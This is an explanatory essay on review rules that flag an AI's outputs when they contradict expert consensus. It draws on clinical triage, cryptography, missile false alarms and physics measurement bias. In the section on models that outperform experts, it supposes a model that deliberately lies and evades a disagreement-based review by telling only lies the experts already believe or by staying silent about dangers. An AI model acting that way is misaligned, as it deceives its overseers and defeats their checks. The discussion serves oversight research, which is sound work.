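# Treating an AI's disagreement with expert consensus as a warning sign

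## How disagreement with experts becomes a trigger for review

Organisations that rely on AI systems for serious work need a way to decide which outputs a person should check. One rule is to check the outputs that contradict what human experts believe. This rule is attractive because people can apply it without knowing the right answer. But it also makes it harder for people to accept an output that is right when the experts are wrong, which matters most when the output is a warning of danger.

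AnsibleHealth, a company in San Francisco, monitors chronically ill patients at home, and its AI agent Sentinel sorts their readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight by urgency. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the agent on 500 past readings, each of which three clinicians also graded. In nine cases, most of the clinicians chose "not an issue", but the agent called for someone to contact the patient within a day or within the hour. Two other physicians reviewed those nine cases, along with eight more that the agent had graded at least two steps above the clinicians' majority on a four-step scale. Neither physician graded any of the seventeen "not an issue". After discussion, they found the agent's alarm justified in eleven cases and debatable in six, where they put the urgency above the majority's grade but below the agent's.

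This does not prove the agent right. The authors all work for the company, the two physicians could read the agent's reasoning before they graded, and nobody traced what happened to the patients. But the case has all the parts of the problem. An *expert consensus* is the answer that most qualified people in a field would give at the time (three clinicians only weakly represent it). A *divergent output* is an AI answer, alarm or recommendation that contradicts the consensus. A *disagreement trigger* is a rule that sends divergent outputs, and only those, to extra review. The two physicians carried out *arbitration*, a further human decision that settles a disagreement between two earlier judgments. The alarm was a *correct novel warning* if a patient was in a danger that the clinicians had not recognised, and a *false alarm* if the danger was not there.

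### Why overseers turn to consensus

Some warnings don't need the support of expert consensus because someone can check them directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the AI company's researchers found with one of its models. The attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Expert opinion had favored HAWK. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, anyone had been free to attack the scheme since 2022, and it had passed expert review twice. Its designers received the mathematics of the attack in June 2026 and had weeks to work through it. Despite the earlier reviews, they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public.

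Kim and colleagues note that the urgency of a home blood pressure reading can't be confirmed the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Urgency is partly a matter of judgment, and following up each reading afterward was impractical, so they used a majority vote of three clinicians as their main standard. That standard was shaky, since all three agreed on only 42.8% of readings and any two of them on 59.7%. Clinicians who graded the same reading twice matched their own earlier grade about three times in four. The researchers knew this and added other comparisons to compensate.

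Answer keys become scarcer as AI systems become more capable. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe overseers who have plenty of tools, including the untrustworthy model itself, but "no straightforward way to be certain" that any of their decisions are correct. They propose studying this problem with "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do but less than specialists. The specialists take part only at the end, when they grade the result. These experiments require specialists who know more than the model, but the goal is a method that still works when no such specialists exist.

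Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the underlying difficulty as a dependency trap, in which people want AI most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that choosing better judges and giving them better tools will probably not be enough, and looks instead to methods such as breaking a hard task into parts that people can evaluate. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from partial judgments, in which an expert can only rule an answer out. These methods take much more work to set up than asking a few qualified people and counting their answers, which partly explains why people so often rely on consensus instead.

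### Four stages at which the rule can act

Training on expert consensus can stop a model from ever producing an answer that diverges from it. Developers train a model by scoring its answers, and the scores may come from experts or from a second AI built to imitate them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how to validate such an imitator. Several experts independently label the same responses. If their agreement is below 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, senior experts refine the standards. The automated judge then has to reproduce the settled expert labels with a score above 0.70 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false positives. This test can't distinguish a judge that has learned the truth from one that has learned the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. If AnsibleHealth had trained Sentinel on the majority votes,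 all seventeen of its disputed alarms would have counted as errors to correct. Weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor labels examples for a more capable model, has the same problem.

At the next stage, the **flag**, someone has to decide whose opinion counts as the consensus and how far an output must differ from it. Of the 467 readings with a majority rating, Sentinel rated 105 as more serious than the majority did. The researchers sent the physicians only the 17 with the widest gaps, and none of the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated as less serious. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) applied a similar rule to stroke patients' records, though there the AI's answers conflicted with those of non-expert staff. For each of eight clinical variables, the researchers drew 20 conflicting cases at random. A panel of two senior stroke physicians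 and four medical students then agreed on a single label for each case, and the study judged both the AI and the staff against that label.

Neither arbitration covered cases on which the AI and the people agreed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds the same priority into its formal model, in which a judge hears two advisers, at least one of whom is more capable than the judge. If both advisers end up with the same answer, the judge is assumed to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. The judge therefore scrutinizes almost nothing but disagreements, and nearly always accepts a *shared error*, a mistake that both advisers make.

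A reviewer then judges whether the flag was justified, and the verdict depends a good deal on the reviewer. Working separately, one physician in the Sentinel study found seven alarms justified and the other found eleven. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy varied with the urologist who served as the reference. The paper distinguishes disagreements between reviewers that signal an error from those that carry information. Arbitration should settle whether a clinical note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, because that is a matter of fact. Clinicians can defensibly differ on whether a note is complete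 enough, so the range of their opinions is worth keeping. Disagreement over an early warning of an unfamiliar danger may well be of this second kind, in which case recording only "upheld" or "rejected" loses part of what the reviewers knew.

Reviewers also have prior beliefs. Recchia and colleagues discuss confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. Confirmation bias may incline a specialist who shares the consensus to reject a divergent alarm, while automation bias may incline them to accept it. The physicians who arbitrated Sentinel's alarms saw both the agent's reasoning and the earlier grades, so the influence of each cannot be separated in that study. Radiologists who arbitrate an AI's cancer alarms in breast screening face similar pressures.

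The last stage is acting on the disagreement. Nothing was done in the Sentinel study because the readings were old, but a recent case in cryptography led to a review. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a set of results with several cryptographers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model had found them. One was a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, the mathematics behind the current US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed this attack. Disagreement with experts did not strictly trigger the review, because specialists had not declared such an attack impossible. The group is also informal. It lists 21 members who serve in a personal capacity, and according to Otto (2026) in *Cryptographers form review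 group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, its website gives no rule for choosing incidents and does not specify whether it has formal authority.

A panel can find no immediate danger and still recommend precautions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far fewer than the attack needs against the weakest settings of the standards. But the group also concluded that if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than the field had believed. It advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, and standards bodies to develop alternatives built on different designs. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also saw no immediate threat to the public from separate weaknesses in older cryptography, which they had reported to the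 US government. They still moved the switch to new encryption on their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### Claims and actions

All of these cases concern unusual claims by an AI. Unusual actions raise a different problem, and a rule that suits one can be a poor rule for the other. Askell and Carlsmith treat the two differently in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They want the model to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and they count deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty. For actions, they ask for a strong prior towards conventional behaviour.

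Their example is a model that finds evidence during a task that the business employing it is committing massive fraud. The model may lack context that would explain the evidence, and it often cannot consult anyone or take time to reflect. Someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it, and it could repeat an error across many conversations. So they want the model to raise concerns or decline to continue, and to intervene independently only when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high. This caution about acting depends on the model being free to say what it believes it has found, since raising a concern is the alternative to acting alone.

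The difference is clearest in how an overseer should treat a good argument. Askell and Carlsmith write that a persuasive case for crossing one of the model's absolute limits, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, should make the model more suspicious that something is wrong. That is reasonable for a short list of catastrophic actions, but applying it to claims would be perverse, because the stronger the evidence for an unrecognised danger, the less anyone would believe it. The boundary between claims and actions blurs when an alarm automatically triggers a response, but an overseer can still hold back the response while letting the alarm through to someone who can investigate.

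### Suppression, and compared with what?

*Suppression* is the loss of a correct warning that would have led to action without the review. Rejection is one form, and training and delay can be others. Sentinel's highest grade calls for contact with the patient within 60 minutes, so an alarm of that grade is lost even if a reviewer upholds it the next morning. Suppression is *systematic* when it affects divergent outputs more often than equally well-supported outputs that agree with the consensus. To measure it, a researcher would need a set of warnings known to be correct, a record of what happened to each, and an estimate of what would have happened without the review.

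If disagreement with expert consensus is the only trigger for review, reviewers never see outputs that agree with the consensus and so cannot suppress them. Any suppression at that stage falls only on outputs that disagree, which makes it systematic almost by definition, so the useful thing to measure is how much occurs. Whether reviewers judge disagreeing outputs more harshly is a separate question, and testing it requires giving them equally well-supported outputs of both kinds.

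The answer can reverse depending on what we estimate would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI issues 100 correct novel warnings and reviewers uphold 70% of them, whether or not anyone would have acted on them anyway. The same arithmetic applies to other figures.

| Warnings acted on without review | Rescued by review | Lost to review | Warnings acted on with review | Net change |
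|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | +70 |
| 40 | 42 | 12 | 70 | +30 |
| 90 | 7 | 27 | 70 | −20 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 | −30 |

If *u* is the share of correct warnings that reviewers uphold and *p* is the share that people would have acted on without a review, the net gain is *u* − *p*, provided that everyone acts on the warnings reviewers uphold. In each of the last three rows, reviewers fail to uphold 30% of the warnings that would have led to action. The net gain falls as *p* rises, from *u* if people would have ignored every correct warning to *u* − 1, which is never above zero, if they would have acted on all of them.

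Real-world values of *p* are hard to find. Kim and colleagues cite studies of remote monitoring and clinical decision software in which staff overrode between 37.9% and 59.6% of alerts. Many of those alerts were presumably false, so the figures don't measure the share of *correct* warnings that staff ignored, but they make it unsafe to assume that an unreviewed alarm leads to action. If an organisation wires its AI's alarms directly to a response, *p* may be close to 1.

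People who disagree about disagreement triggers are often making different guesses about these quantities. Defenders consider the trigger a sound safeguard because they think most outputs that contradict the experts are wrong, false alarms are harmful, and a correct, well-supported warning will pass review. Critics think the trigger suppresses correct warnings, because reviewers share the beliefs that the warning contradicts and because training may remove the warning before any reviewer sees it. A middle position is to keep treating disagreement as a reason to look more closely, but to change the review so that contradicting the consensus is not in itself grounds for rejection.

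## The case for treating disagreement as a warning sign

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still learn something from an AI system's disagreement with the experts, and a short calculation shows how much.

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient is in danger. The model answers such questions correctly with probability *m*, and the experts with probability *h*. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that the model does no worse than usual on the questions the experts get wrong. (Shared errors would break this assumption.) When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the model is right and the experts are wrong is *m*(1 − *h*), and the chance of the reverse is *h*(1 − *m*). The probability that the model is right, given that they disagree, is therefore:

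*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

The table applies this to 1,000 questions on which the experts are right 90% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Model right, experts wrong | Model wrong, experts right | Both wrong | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 1 | 92% |

The result is one half when *m* equals *h*. One side must be wrong in every disagreement, and if both sides make mistakes equally often, either is equally likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the side that makes fewer mistakes is more likely to be right. A model that is right 80% of the time overall is right less than a third of the time when it contradicts these experts.

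An overseer who can check only some outputs also wants to know where the errors are. Experts who are right 90% of the time will contradict 90% of the model's errors, however accurate the model is. In the top row, the experts contradict 260 outputs, including 180 of the model's 200 errors. An overseer who checked 260 outputs at random would expect to find about 52 errors.

### Warnings of rare dangers

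The formula averages over disagreements where the model warns of danger and those where only the experts do. The model's warnings about rare dangers are right much less often than this average. The *base rate* is the share of cases of a given kind in which the danger is real. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and the model and the experts are each as accurate about real dangers as about harmless cases. If the model is exactly as accurate as the experts, its warning and their denial cancel out, and the chance of danger stays at 1 in 1,000.

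A much better model changes this less than one might expect. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and the experts 90%, and they judge 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real dangers. In about 10 of those 100, the model raises an alarm that the experts reject. The model also raises 999 false alarms, and the experts reject about 899 of them. So only about 1.1% of the alarms that the experts reject are real.

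This may be the best argument for reviewing warnings that contradict expert consensus before acting on them, although a 1% chance can still justify a response if missing the danger would do enough harm. The calculation also needs a base rate, but nobody has counted how often unrecognized dangers occur, so in practice the estimate will come from the same experts the warning contradicts.

### Using one model to find another's errors

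Disagreement can point to errors even when the party that disagrees isn't an expert. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this with seven language models from five families, all small by current standards (the largest had 8 billion parameters). One model answered a question, and the researchers recorded the probability that a second model assigned to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. From these probabilities they calculated cross-model perplexity, a score that rises as the probabilities fall. If every token has a probability of one quarter, for example, the score is 4.

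Calculating cross-model perplexity doesn't require an answer key, but the researchers used one to test how well it worked. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

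The gap was widest where models were wrong but confident. When Qwen-7B checked the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of similar size from another family, the AUROC was 0.90. OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than chance. This supports the defenders' case, because an overseer can't rely on an AI system to express doubt when it is wrong. On MMLU, similar-sized checkers from a different family did at least as well as much stronger checkers, presumably because their mistakes differed from those of the model they checked.

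The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where cross-model perplexity scored 0.62 and the model's own uncertainty scored 0.58. On trivia questions without supporting text, the model's own uncertainty did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.75.

Gorbett and Jana also tried a method closer to a disagreement trigger. They had the second model answer the question itself, then compared the two answers. This takes more computing, but it scored 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on GSM8K among pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. Asking the second model whether the first one's answer was correct did little better than chance on most of the tests. People may behave differently, but the contrast is a reason to ask experts for their own answer before they see the AI's.

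An AUROC of 0.73 is useful for deciding what to check first. It is much too low for rejecting answers automatically, since a right answer will look more suspicious than a wrong one in about 27% of comparisons. The signal can also be worse than chance. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions with supporting text, the two models' accuracy differed by only one percentage point, and the AUROC fell to 0.42. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions. According to Gorbett and Jana, disagreement stops being informative when the checker has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it checks, or is hardly more accurate.

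The study never tested a checker that was less accurate than the model it checked, so it doesn't directly support having experts check a model that knows more than they do. Perplexity can also penalize a correct answer because the checker expected different wording. Experts could similarly penalize a correct, novel warning if it describes the danger in terms they don't normally use.

### False alarms in missile warning

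Military officers have had to decide in minutes whether to believe a computer that reported a nuclear attack. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The attack was a simulation. Hart and Goldwater, two US senators who investigated the warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee, blame the "inadvertent introduction of simulated data" into NORAD's computers (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980).

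Not everyone doubted this alarm immediately. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellite data failed to confirm the attack. Yet the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared. The accounts are hard to reconcile, and the case is weaker evidence of good human judgment than people sometimes suggest.

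The evidence from June 3, 1980 is better. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's command post received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

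Within minutes, staff at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they concluded this because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the figures did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Investigators later traced the error to a faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent test messages in which the number of attacking missiles was zero, and the circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

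NORAD ran the system in the same configuration on June 6 to find the fault. The false warning came back, and bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had changed the software to recognize a repeat, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, reports that the change did not immediately identify the error.

Hart and Goldwater argue that the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. But GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because a bomber can take off too early without anyone ordering an attack. On June 3, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

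After the June alerts, commanders added more opportunities for disagreement to the system. Previously, SAC's duty officer was supposed to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would usually first compare NORAD's message with data straight from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the people who decide whether an attack is happening from those who respond to it.

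Their figures show why the system needed this kind of filter. Its designers had made it sensitive enough to avoid missing a launch, so it also picked up many harmless events. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They escalated four cases to a threat assessment, which brings in more senior officials, and none to the final stage, which brings in the president.

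The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction without being sure there was one. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

Petrov and the American staff relied partly on independent evidence and partly on their expectations of how an attack would look. Independent evidence is the better reason to doubt an alarm, because a satellite and a radar detect different physical effects and are unlikely to fail in the same way. An unexpected kind of attack would have fooled anyone who relied only on expectations. Experts who review an AI's warning of an unfamiliar danger may have no independent evidence, only their expectations.

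The officers' record is also easy to overinterpret. No real attack occurred, so ignoring every alarm would have produced the same perfect record. These cases show that people can stop a convincing false alarm, but not how often the same people would have recognized a real one.

### Caution about actions

The bomber crews prepared to take off while others checked the warning, but nobody took an irreversible step. Anthropic asks for similar restraint from the AI itself in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, which sets a strong prior toward conventional behavior. Askell and Carlsmith base this prior on the model's limited context, its difficulty in checking what it finds and the risk of repeated errors. They also argue that a series of plausible steps can lead the model to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.

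Even this reason is about acting on such a conclusion. Askell and Carlsmith consider "just exploring and discussing" it less risky. They want the model's confidence in its claims to follow the evidence, even where official scientific or government bodies disagree. So the prior does not require the model to hide a warning or make it sound less certain than the evidence justifies.

The reasons for the prior still support having a person review the warning. A reviewer may know of an innocent explanation, can look for evidence outside the conversation, and can stop an error before the model repeats it. Askell and Carlsmith expect to give Claude more freedom to act on its own judgment as tools for sharing context and verifying claims improve. An organization could likewise relax its disagreement trigger once reviewers can check the model's evidence directly.

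A trigger also has an advantage over instructions to the model because it can work even if training has failed. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. An overseer who compares the model's answer with the experts' may catch a mistake that the model has missed.

### If the model is better than the experts

One objection is that, by the same formula, the model is more likely than the experts to be right in a disagreement once *m* exceeds *h*. If the model is right 99% of the time and the experts 90%, an overseer who always sided with the experts would be wrong in 99 of 108 disagreements. As models overtake specialists in more fields, treating disagreement as a sign of error could do more harm than good.

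Part of the answer is that a trigger only selects outputs for review. Even in this example, the 108 disagreements contain nine of the model's ten errors. An output has an 8.3% chance of being wrong if it contradicts the experts and about a 0.1% chance if it agrees with them. The overseer should review the disagreements first but expect the model to be right about most of them. If reviewers only repeat what the experts already believe, they will reject 99 correct answers to catch nine errors. This defense works only if the review adds evidence or careful thought that the original consensus lacked.

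Defenders also reply that the formula assumes the model is trying to give the right answer and sometimes fails. A very capable model might instead have learned the wrong aim. For instance, if its developers penalized missed dangers heavily and false alarms hardly at all, it might exaggerate threats even though it understood the facts correctly. It might also deceive people deliberately. Askell and Carlsmith warn that current models, including Claude, may have flawed values because of imperfect training, possibly without being aware of it.

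In either case, a model's accuracy on test questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy in use. Suppose the model scores 99% in testing, but in use it deliberately gives a false answer in 20 of every 1,000 cases, regardless of whether the experts know the truth. The experts would contradict 18 of those 20 answers. The chance that the model is wrong in a given disagreement would rise from 8% to 22%, and higher still in subjects the model had a reason to lie about.

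We don't know how often this happens. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company observed while testing Claude and using it internally. Unintended actions don't have to involve deception, so the report supports the general concern about flawed training more than it supports any particular rate of lying.

The possibility of deception is also a reason to distrust outputs that agree with the experts. Reviewing disagreements can catch a deceptive model that contradicts the experts, but a model that knew what triggered review could avoid it by telling only lies the experts already believed, or by staying silent about a danger they had missed.

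Expert consensus lets people compare a model's claims with beliefs that the model did not produce, provided that the experts didn't form those beliefs by asking the model. This comparison matters most when people would otherwise have to trust the model, and much less when they can check the evidence themselves. For example, the designers of the HAWK signature scheme did not need to know whether Claude was honest, because they could work through the mathematics of the attack.

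## The case that the rule silences correct warnings

Critics of disagreement triggers can accept that disagreement is a good guide to where the errors are. But they argue that, in the review that follows, ordinary habits of checking push the verdict back toward the consensus, even when the reviewers are careful and honest.

### Reviewers who already share the belief

Specialists who review an AI's warning usually learned the subject from the same textbooks and colleagues as the experts the warning contradicts. Their doubts therefore repeat the experts' doubts, and it is easy to mistake them for independent evidence against the warning.

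Suppose experts put the chance of some danger at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An AI system then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 100 to 99, so the danger is slightly more likely than not. But a reviewer who starts from a personal estimate of 1%, then marks the warning down again because the field also doubts it, begins at odds of 1 to 9,801. The same evidence then raises the chance to only about 1%. The second markdown would be fair if the reviewer and the field had based their doubts on separate evidence, but often they haven't.

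Adding reviewers from the same field does little to help, and their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. When intelligence analysts gave correct warnings that led to no action, their superiors often shared the prevailing view.

Dissenters may also back down on their own. In 1915, Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, which describes how strongly its magnetism is tied to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02, but the correct value is about 2. Barnett, an American, had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3. In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng writes that Barnett repeated the experiments after hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

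### One-sided checking

*One-sided checking* means looking for errors in surprising results but not in expected ones. The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas made this mistake, correcting flaws that raised their value but not those that lowered it.

Such corrections can all be legitimate. An apparatus might have two flaws, one that adds 0.3 to a true value of 2.0 and one that subtracts 0.3. The flaws cancel, so the reading is right by luck. An experimenter who expects 1 thinks the reading is too high, looks for something that could have raised it, and finds the first flaw. Removing it fixes a real mistake but lowers the reading to 1.7, which is further from the true value.

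Conversely, people can miss errors in a result they expected. When Nichols and Hull first measured the pressure of light, their result matched Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Two physicists later found several mistakes in the arithmetic, including logarithms taken to the wrong base, and the corrected result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if their mistakes had spoiled the match instead of improving it.

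A famous example comes from *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), a graduation speech at Caltech. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops fall through air, and got a slightly low answer because he used the wrong figure for the air's viscosity. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the last. Scientists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, and those who got a number close to it "didn't look so hard".

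The published values look more like a jump than this slow creep, and the jump came from a new method, X-ray measurement. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), a blog post, lists the values its author could find. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's 1917 value was 1.592, and the modern value is 1.602. The next measurement listed, made with X-rays in 1928, also gave 1.592. X-ray measurements then gave 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, and all three values from 1935 are within 0.001 of the modern one. But the list has no values between 1917 and 1928, and it can't include numbers that experimenters discarded, so Feynman may still be right about how people behaved.

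Millikan's value did have great authority. In 1929 physicists generally trusted it to one part in a thousand, according to a 1935 review quoted by DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics. It was wrong by about six parts in a thousand. When the X-ray results disagreed, physicists directed some of their scrutiny at the X-ray method. In a 1936 Caltech thesis, *Tests of the Validity of the X-Ray Crystal Method for Determining "e"*, Bollman examined the worry that X-rays reflect only from a thin surface layer, which might not represent the whole crystal. Bollman ground the crystals to powder to remove the problem and got almost the same answer as before. Miller was still testing the method three years later in *An Investigation of the Validity of the X-Ray Crystal Method* (1939).

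But physicists checked Millikan's side too. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* describes how they traced most of the discrepancy in the late 1930s to the viscosity figure, which came almost entirely from one of Millikan's students, who had made a subtle experimental error. When physicists put the correct viscosity into Millikan's own data, the oil-drop and X-ray results agreed. The case shows how long a trusted number can go uncorrected, but it is weak evidence that anyone suppressed a better one, because dissenting values had appeared in print years earlier.

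Other cases fit Feynman's description better. Jeng reproduces a graph in which measurements of the speed of light cluster around one value for years, then jump to another, often many error bars away. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the accepted properties of particles, warned in 1980 of a "psychological danger in preparing tables of 'right' answers".

The closest thing to an experiment came from William Fairbank's group, which was searching for free quarks, particles with one or two thirds of an electron's charge. The group first measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small metal spheres, very close to what the theory predicted. It then repeated the analysis with a random number added to the data, and that number stayed secret until the calculations were complete. This time the charges were +0.189 and +0.253, which matched no major theory.

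*Not Normal* (2016), a study of scientific measurements, finds that physics results, unlike medical ones, are more likely to agree if they appeared close together in time. Shared methods could explain some of this pattern, but the study also notes that researchers work hard to find mistakes before publishing a surprising result, and that editors and referees ask harder questions about it. This scrutiny often catches mistakes. For instance, early claims that neutrinos had traveled faster than light were dropped before publication. Critics of disagreement triggers can accept this, but they argue that scrutinizing only surprising results leaves errors in the results that nobody questions.

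### Retesting only the disagreements

One-sided checking is part of *discrepant analysis*, a method for evaluating medical tests. Evaluators often have to compare a new test with an imperfect reference test. In discrepant analysis, they run both tests on every sample, use a third test only where the first two disagree, and treat its result as the truth. Laboratories did this in the 1990s with DNA-based tests for chlamydia, because the older method of growing the bacteria missed infections.

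The table gives an invented example with 1,000 samples.

| | Both tests positive | Only new test positive | Only reference positive | Both tests negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected (100) | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Not infected (900) | 0 | 30 | 0 | 870 |

The new test detects 80 of the 100 infections. Suppose the third test is perfect. It finds 20 infections among the 50 disagreements, 10 of which the new test had caught. Adding the 70 infections that both tests detected gives 90 known infections, of which the new test detected 80. Its sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, appears to be 89% when it is really 80%. The evaluators count the 10 infections that both tests missed as healthy samples because nobody retested them.

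A worthless third test would make the new test look even better. If the evaluators tossed a coin for each disagreement, they would on average declare 20 of the 40 samples in the second column infected, and 5 of the 10 in the third. The new test would then appear to detect 90 of 95 infections, or 95%. Retesting can turn a disagreement into a success for the new test, but it never removes a success that was counted only because both tests made the same error.

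Here the bias favors the newcomer, whereas the physicists' checking favored the established value. The direction of the bias depends on who settles the disagreements. A neutral third test will make an AI system look better than it is, while a reviewer who shares the experts' beliefs will make the experts look better than they are. The physicians who arbitrated Sentinel's alarms also saw only disagreements, so their verdicts could improve the agent's record but not reveal a danger that everyone had missed.

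### The burden of proof

When a reviewer can't decide whether a warning is correct, the consensus normally stands. The experts never had to prove that the danger was absent, so every unresolved case counts against the warning.

This default can be far too strict when missing a danger would do great harm. Suppose a response uses resources worth *c* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. Responding is then worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds *c*/*L*. If *L* is 50 times *c*, the threshold is 2%. A reviewer who upholds only warnings that seem more likely true than false will reject those with a 2% to 50% chance of being true, even though they justify a response.

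Reviewers who look for flaws also tend to find them. Suppose a sound analysis has 20 steps, and each has a 5% chance of containing a small mistake that doesn't affect the conclusion. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If reviewers reject an analysis for any mistake, they will throw out nearly two thirds of sound analyses like this one. An equally flawed analysis that supported the experts would pass, because nobody would read it as closely.

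Defenders of the rule can answer that someone has to bear the burden of proof, and that an organization that responded to every unrefuted alarm would soon run out of money and patience. That is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't justify demanding as much for a cheap precaution as for an expensive one, or accepting the experts' own answer without examining it.

### An example with 1,100 outputs

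These habits can do harm even when a review improves accuracy overall. In this invented example, an AI gives 1,100 yes-or-no answers about possible dangers. Experts agree with 1,000 of them, and 50 of those are wrong. The other 100 are warnings the experts reject, and 40 of those are right. Reviewers examine only these warnings, and they reject 95% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones.

| Outputs | AI right | AI wrong |
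|---|---|---|
| Agree with experts, not reviewed | 950 | 50 |
| Diverge, upheld by reviewers | 16 | 3 |
| Diverge, rejected by reviewers | 24 | 57 |

The review catches 57 errors, loses 24 correct warnings and leaves uncorrected the 50 mistakes that the AI shares with the experts. If the organization adopts the experts' answer whenever reviewers reject the AI's, it gets 1,023 answers right. The AI alone gets 990 right and the experts alone get 1,010, so a manager who counted errors would keep the review.

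But a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm. If the organization would otherwise have acted on all 100 warnings, the review spares it 57 false alarms but causes it to miss 24 dangers. The review then does net harm if a missed danger is more than about 2.4 times (57/24) as bad as a false alarm. However, if people would have acted on fewer than 40% of the correct warnings without the review, the review increases the number they act on.

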